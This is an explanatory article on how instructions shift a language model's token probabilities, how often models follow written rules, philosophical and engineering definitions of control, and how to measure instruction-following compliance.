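# Whether language models can control their own outputs: instructions, self-reports and enforced constraints

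## How an instruction acts on a language model's output

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Further training, called post-training, then teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain character. Users control the model mostly through written instructions, such as to answer in French, use fewer than 200 words or avoid semicolons. A company that lets a model operate its software may instruct it never to delete a file without asking. Users can also ask the model whether it will comply, and it usually answers yes.

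Neither a request nor the model's reply to it determines what the model then outputs. Researchers have measured how often outputs follow a stated rule, how well a model's statements about itself predict its behaviour, and what software outside the model can guarantee about its outputs. These results are hard to understand without knowing roughly how a model produces text, because an instruction can affect that process in only one way.

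### Tokens, scores and the choice of the next token

A model works in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary, the full list of tokens, typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. To produce the next token, the model processes its context, which is all the text available to it at that point, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit.

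*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes how a model calculates a logit for each token. The network turns the whole context into one list of numbers, h. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list, w, and a constant, b, both set during training. The token's logit is z = w·h + b, which is large when w and h are closely aligned. Only h changes from one context to the next, so an instruction can change the next token only by changing h.

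A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service model with only four possible next tokens:

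| Candidate token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The last step is decoding, which picks one token. A sampling decoder picks at random according to the tokens' probabilities, so at T = 1 this toy model would escalate about one case in five. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely token, so it would look up the order every time. The software then appends the chosen token to the context and runs the computation again for the next one.

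Developers usually put their standing rules in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation. Its tokens are in the same context as the user's message, any documents or tool results, and the answer so far, and they all feed into the same h. Nothing in this loop stores the rules separately or checks the output against them.

### An instruction as a shift in the scores

One way to see what an instruction does is to run the model twice on the same request, once with the instruction and once without, and compare the two sets of probabilities. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjustable instruction-following, builds on an existing technique that does this at every token and then mixes the results:

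log p = (1 − α) · log p(without) + α · log p(with) + a constant

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting. At α = 0.5 the instruction acts at half strength, and above 1 it acts more strongly than it would from the prompt alone. The test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Without the instruction, six fairly small models (1.2 to 14 billion parameters) satisfied 8.5% to 10.0% of the prompts, which is the rate of accidental compliance. With the instruction in the prompt, they satisfied 53.4% to 83.4%. At half strength the figures fell in between, from 14.0% to 50.1%. Raising α to 1.5 improved compliance in four of the six models, left it unchanged in one and slightly reduced it in one. Beyond 2, the text began to lose coherence.

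Unlike a software command, an instruction to a language model can take effect partially, because it raises and lowers the scores of possible next tokens by large or small amounts.

The effects of an instruction can also be large in one case and small in the next. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, and told it not to use that word. Among the prompts where the model was otherwise almost sure to use the word, the instruction worked about half the time. Where it worked, the word's average probability dropped from 0.93 to 0.22. Where it failed, the probability dropped only from 0.94 to 0.86. Part of that contrast comes from sorting the cases by outcome, as Rana points out, but the two groups looked the same before the instruction was added, and only the forbidden word in the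 instruction varied.

The effect of an instruction also depends on its kind. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared the internal computations of 17 models with and without system prompts. It reports that persona and format prompts changed those computations deeply, while safety prompts barely did, even though a simple probe could detect the prompt at every layer. Deeper changes tended to come with larger effects on behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.76). So a rule can be present in a model's internal state and still have little effect on its output.

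### What post-training adds

A base model, which has had only its initial training, treats an instruction as text to continue, and a plausible continuation is another instruction. Post-training makes compliance the likely continuation. The clearest sign of this is that further post-training makes models follow the same instructions more reliably. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes extra training that rewarded models whenever a program confirmed that they had followed a rule. Three models that had already been through post-training improved on the IFEval test from 81.1% to 92.2%, from 74.7% to 89.1% and from 61.7% to 74.5%. Two base models scored about 88% after the same training. They have no earlier scores for comparison because the test requires a chat format, which base models lack.

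Post-training leaves most of a base model's token choices unchanged. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a way to check this by taking each token that a post-trained model ranks first and looking up how the base model would have ranked it in the same context. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) cites the result that the base model would have made the same choice 77.7% of the time. It also cautions, by analogy, that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the whole difficulty would lie in knowing which 5% to change.

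More recent work suggests that the share depends on the training method. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the comparison on reasoning and mathematics problems and found that training on worked examples also shifted the surface style of the text, whereas reinforcement learning made fewer and more selective changes. In either case, whether the model obeys a rule depends on a minority of tokens where the trained shift has to be big enough.

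### Why a forbidden token keeps some probability

The exponential function in softmax is never zero, so a token with a finite logit always keeps some probability (rounding inside the computer aside). In the toy example, `deny_request` starts at 1.9%. Lowering its logit by 3 brings it to about 0.1%, and each further tenfold reduction requires lowering the logit by about another 2.3. An instruction produces finite shifts, so under plain sampling it can make a forbidden token rare but can't exclude it. Software outside the model can exclude it by removing it from the list of candidates before sampling.

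Most systems sample from only part of the list. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes the poor quality of plainly sampled text to an "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together come up too often. Truncated sampling removes this tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. All other tokens get a probability of exactly zero, and the decoder scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the toy example, top-p at 0.9 removes `deny_request`.

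That guarantee depends only on a token's rank, not on whether the rule forbids it. If the developer had forbidden `escalate_case`, top-k with k = 2 would still keep it, because it ranks second, and would raise its probability from 20.2% to 24.1%. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that cutting off tokens below a threshold can ensure that every sampled token has a nonzero probability of occurring in the language being modelled. A semicolon meets that condition in most English paragraphs, even if the system prompt forbids semicolons. When Rana sampled with top-p at 0.9, the forbidden word still appeared in 44% of samples on the prompts that called most strongly for it.

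Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it keeps only the most probable token. It always outputs a forbidden token that has a probability of 60% and never outputs one at 0.1%. An instruction that lowers a word's probability from 94% to 86% therefore measurably affects the model but doesn't change the greedy output.

### How small probabilities accumulate

Suppose a system prompt forbids semicolons, an answer has 60 places where one could occur, and the instruction cuts the probability to 0.1% at each place. The chance that the answer contains no semicolons is 0.999 to the power of 60, or 94.2%, so about 5.8% of answers break the rule. If the instruction cuts the probability only to 1% at each place, the chance of no semicolons is 0.99 to the power of 60, or 54.7%, and about 45% of answers break the rule.

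A longer answer has more places where the model can break an instruction, which can raise the chance of a violation as much as a weaker instruction does. With a 0.1% chance at each of 600 places, about 45% of answers will contain a violation, the same as with a 1% chance at each of 60 places. To keep violations below 1% of answers with 60 places, the rate at each place has to fall to roughly one in 6,000.

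The calculation assumes plain sampling and that what happens at one place doesn't affect the probability at the others. The second assumption isn't strictly true, because each token becomes part of the context and changes the scores for later tokens. One semicolon may well make another more likely, which would concentrate the violations in fewer answers. If a violation at one place always meant violations at all 60, only 0.1% of answers would break the rule. No pattern of dependence can push the share above 60 × 0.1%, or 6%, so the calculated 5.8% is close to the worst case for that average rate.

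Assuming a constant rate is a bigger simplification. In Rana's experiment, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of samples on the prompts that barely called for it and 44% on those that called for it most. Suppose one prompt in ten has a per-place rate of 1% and the others have a rate of zero. The average rate is still 0.1%, and about 4.5% of all answers break the rule, but 45% of answers to the bad prompts do. A developer whose test prompts all came from the other nine-tenths would see no failures.

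### Sampling variation and sensitivity to context

People often say that instructions to a language model are "only probabilistic". The phrase covers two separate problems, and they need different remedies.

Sampling variation is a difference in output between runs of the same prompt, caused by the random draw. Sensitivity to context is a difference in output caused by a small change in the prompt, which changes the scores and so changes the output even without a random draw.

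Setting the temperature to zero addresses sampling variation, because software normally treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding (the formula itself would divide by zero). On shared servers, however, outputs can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports sending a large model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

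The cause was rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference in the last digits determines which one is chosen. After the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. Hardware can have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that one reasoning model's greedy accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9% across machine set-ups, but hardly varied when the calculations used higher precision. These differences compound over a conversation, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) still measured high unreliability at temperature zero.

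Engineering can fix all of that, but not sensitivity to context. Greedy decoding is a fixed rule for getting from a context to an output, and a fixed rule can still give similar contexts very different outputs. *When Stability Fails* (2026) shows that this sensitivity can occur even with little variation between runs. Models picked 20 genes from an unchanging table of results, using two prompts that differed only in whether they stressed statistical significance or size of effect. For some models the two lists hardly overlapped, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time it ran. Some difference is fair, since a change of emphasis is arguably a change in the request.

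In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the word limit in 48 prompts. They found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second.

The same team wrote nine close variants of every IFEval prompt. Some reworded it, some added a harmless extra request, and some changed a detail such as the word count. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed the original and all nine variants in only 78.4% of cases. The best open model, for which outside experimenters can be sure that decoding is greedy, scored 92.1% and 71.0%. Some drop is expected, because each task now has ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently at 95.9%, it would have passed all ten about 66% of the time.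 Its actual rate was higher, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. But it also failed variants of some tasks whose original prompt it passed.

Greedy decoding can make this worse. If a small rewording raises a forbidden token's probability from 49% to 51%, and one other token has the remaining probability, the violation rate at that point rises from 49% to 51% under sampling but from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding. A developer who runs one prompt 100 times at temperature zero and sees no violations has therefore tested only one context, while real users will each supply a different one.

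## What would count as a model controlling its output

Even if a model's output meets a rule a hundred times on one prompt, whether the model controlled that output depends on what "control" means. People use the word for at least four things. One instruction, "answer in under 50 words", is enough to tell them apart.

| Sense of control | What it means here | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The model wrote the words | Check that the text came from the model and not from a template or another program |
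| Target control | Answers stay under the limit in varied circumstances, and change when the limit changes | Ask many kinds of question under several limits and count the matches |
| Self-correction | The model registers that an answer is running long and fixes it without help | Push an answer off course, give no feedback, and see whether it recovers |
| Deliberate regulation | The model adjusts its own internal states to serve a goal | Tell it to keep a running word count in mind, or not to, and look for the difference in its internal activity |

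If control means only that the model produced the text, a 400-word answer counts as controlled because the model wrote it. This sense of control is useful only for working out where a text came from.

Most users have target control in mind, but it's easy to measure badly. Nearly any model will name the capital of France in under 50 words, whatever its instructions. A model that always wrote 40 words would score 100% on that limit without any control over length, and it would fail if asked for at least 200 words. A test should therefore use questions that invite long answers and set more than one length limit.

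A model could pass even that test without tracking how long its answer has become, because post-training may have made short texts likely after such an instruction. Self-correction requires the model to respond to the answer's length as it writes. Deliberate regulation concerns states that may never show in the text, so researchers have to examine the network's activity to test for it.

### Frankfurt on guidance

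Philosophers have studied the same problem in bodily movement. A person's arm can go up because they raise it or because of a spasm, and the two movements may look identical. In his 1978 article *The problem of action*, Frankfurt described the task as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him".

Causal theories of action explain the contrast by what came before the movement. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* sets out a version in which a person did something intentionally only if they intended to do it. Frankfurt looked at what happens during the movement. He counts a movement as an action if it happens under the agent's guidance, which doesn't require visible intervention. His example is a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. Being ready and able to step in is enough for the car to be under his guidance, even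 though he touches nothing.

For the 50-word rule, many compliant answers therefore can't establish guidance, because a 38-word answer may never have needed correcting. Guidance depends on what the model would have done if the answer had started to run long, which can be tested by causing an answer to run long and observing how the model continues.

Frankfurt also compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. The movement looks much the same, but only the first spider is moving its own legs. Similarly, a program that cuts off every answer after the 49th word ensures that the outputs follow the length rule, so their compliance provides no evidence about the model's control.

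### Shepherd on repeated success

*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) comes closer to a way of measuring control. It describes a bad batter called Frankie, who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings wildly and hits one. Frankie's intention caused the swing, and the result matched the intention exactly. He still didn't control where the ball went, because he couldn't repeat the hit if the pitch were an inch higher or a mile per hour faster.

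Shepherd therefore defines an agent's degree of control over an intention as its success rate at matching the intention's content, across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which it has that intention and tries to carry it out. The match can be looser or tighter, so control can be measured at different tolerances. In his example, a darts player hits the bullseye on 11 throws out of 100, lands within one inch of it on 46 and within five inches on 82. A developer could likewise report how many answers come in under 50 words, under 55 and under 75, and would learn more than from the pass rate alone.

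"Well-chosen" is the important term here, because nobody could tell how lucky Frankie was from two trials, or even from a thousand easy ones. Shepherd distinguishes narrow control, where only the agent's own condition varies, from wide control, where the surroundings vary too. For a model, the closest equivalent is rerunning one prompt versus changing the prompt. He also distinguishes cold control from hot control, where the agent has to act against a competing motive, as a nervous basketball player does at the free-throw line. Even if a model has no motives, this suggests a useful test, which is to combine the 50-word limit with questions that strongly invite a long answer.

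### Whether either account needs a conscious agent

Neither definition mentions consciousness. Frankfurt chose spiders to show that the contrast between doing and undergoing isn't special to people. Later philosophers extended guidance to habitual and automatic actions, and according to *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), their theories explain action without citing psychological states as causes. That review finds the existing versions problematic, so they are weak support. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, raises a reply on behalf of causal theories by asking whether anyone can be sure that spiders lack intentions. If spiders do have intentions, they are not a counterexample to those theories, but showing that the intentions are conscious would still take a separate argument.

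Philosophers include awareness when they describe the fuller, human kind of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts simpler behaviour as action in a "fairly weak sense" and adds that people are commonly aware of what they are doing and for what purpose. Pacherie, a philosopher of action, likewise discusses the minimal conditions for agency first and conscious agency separately.

Shepherd's account is more demanding in one respect, since it requires an intention, which he treats as a state that represents an outcome and can help bring it about in the normal way. In his later book *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) writes of "plan-states", which need not take the form of sentences. He has argued elsewhere that people underestimate how much consciousness contributes to human control, but that claim is about how humans achieve control and does not change his definition of control.

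A language model could in principle have an intention in this thin sense, but an instruction in its context doesn't guarantee one. The safety prompts in *The System Prompt Illusion* left a trace in the models but had little of the causal effect that an intention must have.

Control may not require knowledge either. Carter and Shepherd examined and rejected several theories on which an agent controls an action only if it knows that it is doing it or knows how to do it. If they are right, a model could reliably keep its answers short and still be wrong about whether it does.

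### The engineers' definition

In control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and cruise control, a system is controllable if, for every starting state and every target output, some input brings the system from that state to that output. This definition does not involve intentions.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of reachability for prompts. The starting state x₀ is text that the experimenter can't change, the input u is a prompt placed before it, and the output y is what the model produces next, normally under greedy decoding. An output is reachable from x₀ if some prompt leads the model to produce it, but typing the desired output into the context doesn't count.

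Full controllability would mean that every possible sequence of tokens is reachable from every possible text, which nobody could check. Bhargava and colleagues therefore defined a version that experiments can estimate. For a given collection of starting texts and target outputs, a model is k-ε controllable if

Pr(y is not reachable with a prompt of at most k tokens) ≤ ε

The experiments tested whether a prompt of up to ten tokens could make a model produce a single target token. The starting texts were Wikipedia extracts, and the models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the target was the token that actually came next in the extract, a search found a prompt that worked in over 97% of 5,000 cases. For the 75 tokens that a model already ranked as most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the targets came from the whole range of likelihoods, down to the least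 likely token in the vocabulary, it succeeded in 46% of cases for Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. The paper also proves an upper limit on how far a prompt can change the output of one layer of self-attention, the component through which tokens influence each other. Part of the layer's output comes from the fixed text. If the portion of that part pointing away from the target is larger than k × γ, where γ depends on the fixed text and the layer's weights, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The limit rises with k, so longer prompts can cancel more. Because the proof covers only a single layer, it doesn't establish which sentences a whole model can't be made to write.

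Showing that an output is reachable also doesn't show that the model follows instructions, because the search could use any tokens, including nonsense. Some ten-token string might make a model give a short answer even if the instruction "answer in under 50 words" does not. Full controllability would also be a problem for anyone who wants a rule kept, since some prompt could make the model produce any forbidden output.

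### GenCtrl: estimating what a user can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Apple and two universities, moved the question closer to ordinary use by treating a conversation as a control process. The conversation begins with an opening message, x₀. At each turn the user supplies an input, the model replies, and a fixed measuring function turns the reply into a value, such as its length in characters. The reachable set for one opening contains every value the user's inputs can produce within a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening.

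Requiring a value to be reachable from every opening is strict, so the framework allows exceptions. A value belongs to the α-controllable set if it is reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. In the paper's illustration, there are four openings and the user asks for sentences of length 1 to 10. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, those lengths make up the controllable set for α = 25%.

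Nobody can try all inputs, so the method samples them and puts a bound on the error. Guarantees of this type are called "probably approximately correct": with high probability, the estimate is nearly right. The first bound says how many conversations to sample from one opening:

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

N is the number of possible values, with a continuous scale divided into bins. The method ignores any value that appears in less than a fraction p of conversations, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing a value that it should have found. If a value has probability of at least p, the chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such values, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten values and both p and δ at 5%, 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this case by repeating the procedure 200 times on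 one model, and found that about 40 samples would have been enough.

The second bound gives the number of openings:

k ≥ ln(ε·δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

δ_C is the share of the overall error probability due to sampling too few openings. The experiments use 10% for α and 5% for the other tolerances. For ten values, this means about 60 openings and 200 conversations from each opening.

The procedure guarantees a limit on wrong inclusions, which are values in the estimated set that fewer than 90% of openings can reach. With 95% confidence, their total weight is less than ε, where each value is weighted in proportion to the share of openings that can reach it. The paper also states that the estimate never leaves out a value that belongs. That seems right only for values that every opening can reach, because the procedure keeps a value only if all the sampled openings reached it. Suppose 95% of openings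 can reach a value and the rest never do. The value belongs to the set because 95% is above the 90% threshold, but the chance that 60 sampled openings all reach it is 0.95 to the power of 60, or under 5%. A verdict of "not controllable" can therefore result from just one or two sampled openings that fail to reach a value.

The guarantee requires independent samples and bounded measured values, but no information about the model's internals. It holds only for the openings, request wording and measuring function that the tester chose. For example, a company could use its customers' questions as openings, "answer in under N words" as the request and a word counter as the measure. The result would cover only those questions and that wording. It wouldn't rule out that a better-worded request would work, whereas Bhargava's search looks for any prompt that works.

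### What small models did

In the main test, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters had to write a story with a given formality, from 0% to 100%, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message with both numbers and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation lasted up to five turns. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable, and all tended towards formal text. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

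Many models overshot the target after feedback instead of settling on it, going from too formal to too informal or the reverse, even though each message contained both numbers. The published conversations with Qwen3-4B, the best performer, show a success and a failure. Asked for 25.65%, it first wrote a line about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today" and scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it started at 99.72%. It told the reader to proceed to the designated location "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", then "at once" again, and its score never fell below 99.6%.

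Some of this error comes from the scale. The scoring network separates 96% formal from 99.6% formal, a difference that means very little to a person, and the model had only five examples from which to infer it. But models also missed by wide margins. In a comparison of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, given no examples, the largest still missed the requested formality by about 25 points on average, compared with 33 for random scores.

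Requests with exact answers also gave mixed results, and a model that did well on one task could do poorly on another. When the task was to produce a string of 1 to 10 characters, Gemma3-4B did best, covering 80% of the range. When it was to produce an even or odd number, Qwen3-4B was perfect, but Gemma3-4B, which had done well on formality, did not qualify as fully controllable. Qwen3-4B had full coverage on formality but covered only 7% of the range when asked for a given average word length, and it tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

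SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy when users asked it for an even or odd number. It still counted as not controllable, because the test requires success from nearly every opening and the model failed from some of them. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* reported that the model "fails completely", which overstates the result.

A model that can produce every output in a range may still not produce the one requested. In a test on image generators, two models could produce every level of colour saturation, so they counted as controllable, but the level they produced had a correlation below 0.1 with the level requested. Similarly, a text model that wrote 300 words when asked for 30, and 30 when asked for 300, could reach both lengths but would be useless to anyone who didn't know it reversed the two. Cheng and colleagues therefore report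 how well results match requests separately, as calibration. Target control requires both calibration and the ability to produce the full range of outputs.

The language models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters, and The Decoder notes that the tests included no frontier systems. Coverage increased with model size, so these particular failures probably don't occur in much larger models. It is less clear how much calibration would improve, because most of the gain on formality came below 4 billion parameters.

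### From a user's control to self-control

All of these experiments measure a user's control over a model. In the formality test, a script stored the target, compared it with a scoring network's measurement of the text, and wrote the correction, while the model only responded.

To count as controlling its output, a model would have to keep using the target as it writes, measure its own text against it, and act on the difference. The simplest experiment compares three groups of trials. One gets full feedback with scores, another gets only "check your answer and revise it if necessary", and a third gets no second turn. If unaided checking closes much of the gap between no revision and full feedback, the model is doing some of its own measuring.

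That design needs a safeguard, because a model asked to revise might shorten any text. For the 50-word rule, the tester could give the model drafts of 44 and 63 words and tell it to change only those over the limit. A model that trims both isn't detecting which one is too long.

Timing limits self-correction in a single pass because a model can't take back a token it has already output. Under a 50-word limit, a model can still end its answer in time at word 40, but at word 51 it has already broken the rule. The same is true once it has output a forbidden semicolon. To follow rules like these, the model has to act before the violation or correct a draft that the user never sees.

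Self-control would also make a model less controllable in the engineers' sense, because some inputs would have less effect on its output. Suppose a developer limits answers to 50 words, and a pasted document contains an instruction to write an essay. A model that stays under the limit is less controllable through the document, but this is an improvement for the developer who set the limit.

### The objection that there is no self

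Saying that a language model controls its output can sound like a category mistake. The answer comes from a loop that adds one token at a time, and the "I" that promises to be brief is more text from the same loop, so it is unclear what would be doing the controlling. Frankfurt's example of pupils widening when the light fades supports this objection. The widening serves a purpose, but it is guided by a mechanism inside the person rather than by the person. If a model does track the length of its answers, the objector will say that this too is only a mechanism at work, and that nothing in the model corresponds to the person.

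The objection that a model may have no self doesn't undermine the tests for target control and self-correction, because they count matches and recoveries regardless of who is responsible for them. The pupil of an eye would pass a test of self-correction because it adjusts to changes in light. A developer who needs answers under 50 words needs the same success rate whether or not the model has a self. The measurements don't justify treating a model's promise as a commitment or blaming it for a failure, and the objection does count against doing so.

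Deliberate regulation is more open to objection because its definition includes acting on purpose. As a substitute for testing purpose, researchers check whether an internal state changes in the direction an instruction asks for. They have to compare instructions that mention the same thing, such as "keep a word count in mind" and "do not keep a word count in mind", because mentioning a count might itself activate the idea. Someone who believes that only subjects can have purposes can accept a positive result and deny that it shows a purpose. They would be disagreeing about the word "purpose", not about whether the instruction changed the internal state.

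The tests do require deciding what counts as part of the system, but an engineer can do this without a theory of the self. If a word counter returns "63 words" and the model then shortens its answer, the model and the counter together have corrected a deviation, but this doesn't show that the model can do so alone.

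## Measuring how often instructions are followed

For a written rule, the measure of target control is the compliance rate, the share of trials in which the output satisfies the rule. To measure it, a tester turns the rule into a check, chooses inputs like those the model will receive in use, and runs each input more than once. The results should include the compliance rate for each rule and the share of trials in which the output satisfies all the rules.

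### Turning a rule into a check

A program can check compliance with many rules. IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) made this a standard method, with 25 types of rules, including minimum word counts and required keywords. Even these checks are approximate. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) points out that the IFEval team found its program rejecting answers in which a required phrase was highlighted, and had to add a second, looser check.

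A check can also be too easy to pass. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) wrote programs to check 36 types of rule, tested 15 models, and then audited the answers that passed. One rule required code blocks, and in 82.4% of the answers that passed it, the model had typed the opening and closing markers with nothing between them. Testers should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

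The check should return yes or no, because partial credit overstates how often models follow instructions. In Vasileva's study, models averaged 78.6% in partial credit on a rule against using any word twice, but only 28.4% of answers fully complied. Rules used together must also be compatible. When Vasileva's software combined rules at random, it discarded about 32% of the sets of four and 98% of the sets of twelve because they conflicted.

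Programs can't check whether a text has a clear purpose or supports its claims, so testers often have a second model, called a judge, read the answer and decide whether it follows such instructions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini as a judge with two human experts on 250 answers. The judge's agreement scores with the experts were 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' score with each other was 0.94.

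That may not be good enough when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of answers break a rule, and the judge misses 20% of the bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. It will flag 6.5% of answers, and three-quarters of those flags will be false alarms. A tester who has estimated both error rates from human labels can correct the figure: (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. But a small error in those estimates can change the result a lot. If the tester had estimated that the judge wrongly fails 6% of good answers instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be 0.7%.

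Judges can also be too lenient. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a judge passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten rules, but a program found that only 21.3% followed all ten. In another experiment he cites, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave higher marks to their own answers. It's safer to use a program where possible, and to give a judge one rule at a time.

### Choosing inputs and repeating them

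The test inputs should include requests that make the rule harder to follow. If the system will hold long conversations, the test has to include them too, because compliance tends to decline over many turns. For an agent, the test has to cover what the model does with its tools as well as what it writes. Running the same inputs without the instruction shows how often the model would have complied anyway.

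Purpura and colleagues chose their inputs well. They combined writing tasks, products and lists of 1 to 20 rules into 765,472 prompts, then drew 4,000 of them so that each of their 21 rules appeared about equally often at each list length. Without that balancing, a rule that appeared mostly in long lists would seem harder to follow than it is. Newly generated prompts also protect against memorisation. The IFEval prompts have been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them.

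Testers should run each input several times at the settings the real system will use, but repeats are weaker evidence than new inputs. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt kept every rule. If the attempts had failed independently, this would have raised the success rate by 51 to 54 points at its peak, but it rose by only 22 to 24. The five texts were nearly always different, but the models kept failing on the same prompts. With 300 runs available, a tester will usually learn more about the overall rate from 300 prompts run once than from 30 prompts run ten times. A few repeats still help show whether failures are scattered across prompts or concentrated on certain ones.

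### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a model breaks a rule at a true rate p, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that breaks a rule in 1% of its answers has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. So 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

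This calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent. Kutomanov cites an analysis of test sets that contained groups of related questions, such as questions about the same text. The true standard errors were up to three times as large as the simple formula gave, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent trials. In a case that bad, 300 clean trials would be equivalent to about 33, and the upper limit would be about 9%.

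The calculation is also a reason to test rules together. If a developer tests ten rules separately and each passes 300 trials, each rule could still fail 1% of the time, and up to 10% of answers could break at least one rule. If 300 answers each follow all ten rules, the 1% limit applies to the ten rules combined.

Reporting only the average share of rules followed can hide the fact that a model never followed all of them in any one text. In *ULTRABENCH*, Yun, Peng and Shang (2025) gave models about 75 rules per text, each checked by a program. GPT-4.1 followed 80% of them, but none of the seven models in the main comparison followed every rule in even one text.

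### Familiar rules and unfamiliar ones

Scores on IFEval are now high. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts in the test by Dong and colleagues, which leaves little room for improvement. But those prompts average only about 1.5 rules each, and model developers know exactly which types of rule to expect.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the 2025 paper whose extra training raised three models' IFEval scores by 11 to 14 points, also reports that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar rules and did much worse on new ones. The paper introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 58 new types of rule that a program can check, chosen to be unlike the familiar ones. Because of this overfitting, a gain on IFEval alone is weak evidence that a model will follow a company's own unusual rules.

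Training can also help models meet more varied requirements, though the improvement is smaller. Kutomanov describes AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written dialogues, each with up to 20 criteria. GPT-5 in reasoning mode met every criterion in 77.9% of the dialogues. Reinforcement learning that rewarded Llama 4 Maverick only for meeting every criterion improved its result by 6.7 points. The scores came from a judge model that matched the experts' labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.723, where 1 is perfect).

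### How failures add up as rules accumulate

A model is more likely to break at least one rule when it has more rules to follow, just as it is more likely to break a given rule somewhere in a longer answer. If it keeps each of ten rules 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it keeps all ten in about 60% of its answers (0.95^10). To keep all ten 95% of the time, it would need to keep each one about 99.5% of the time.

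This model assumes that failures are independent and that adding rules doesn't make each one harder to follow. The experiment by Harada and colleagues tests both assumptions. GPT-4o followed a single rule 94% of the time. At that rate, it would have followed ten rules together 54% of the time, but it did so only 21% of the time. The second assumption failed, because the success rate on each rule fell to 85% when there were ten. The independence assumption held up well, since 0.85 to the power of 10 is 20%, close to the observed 21%.

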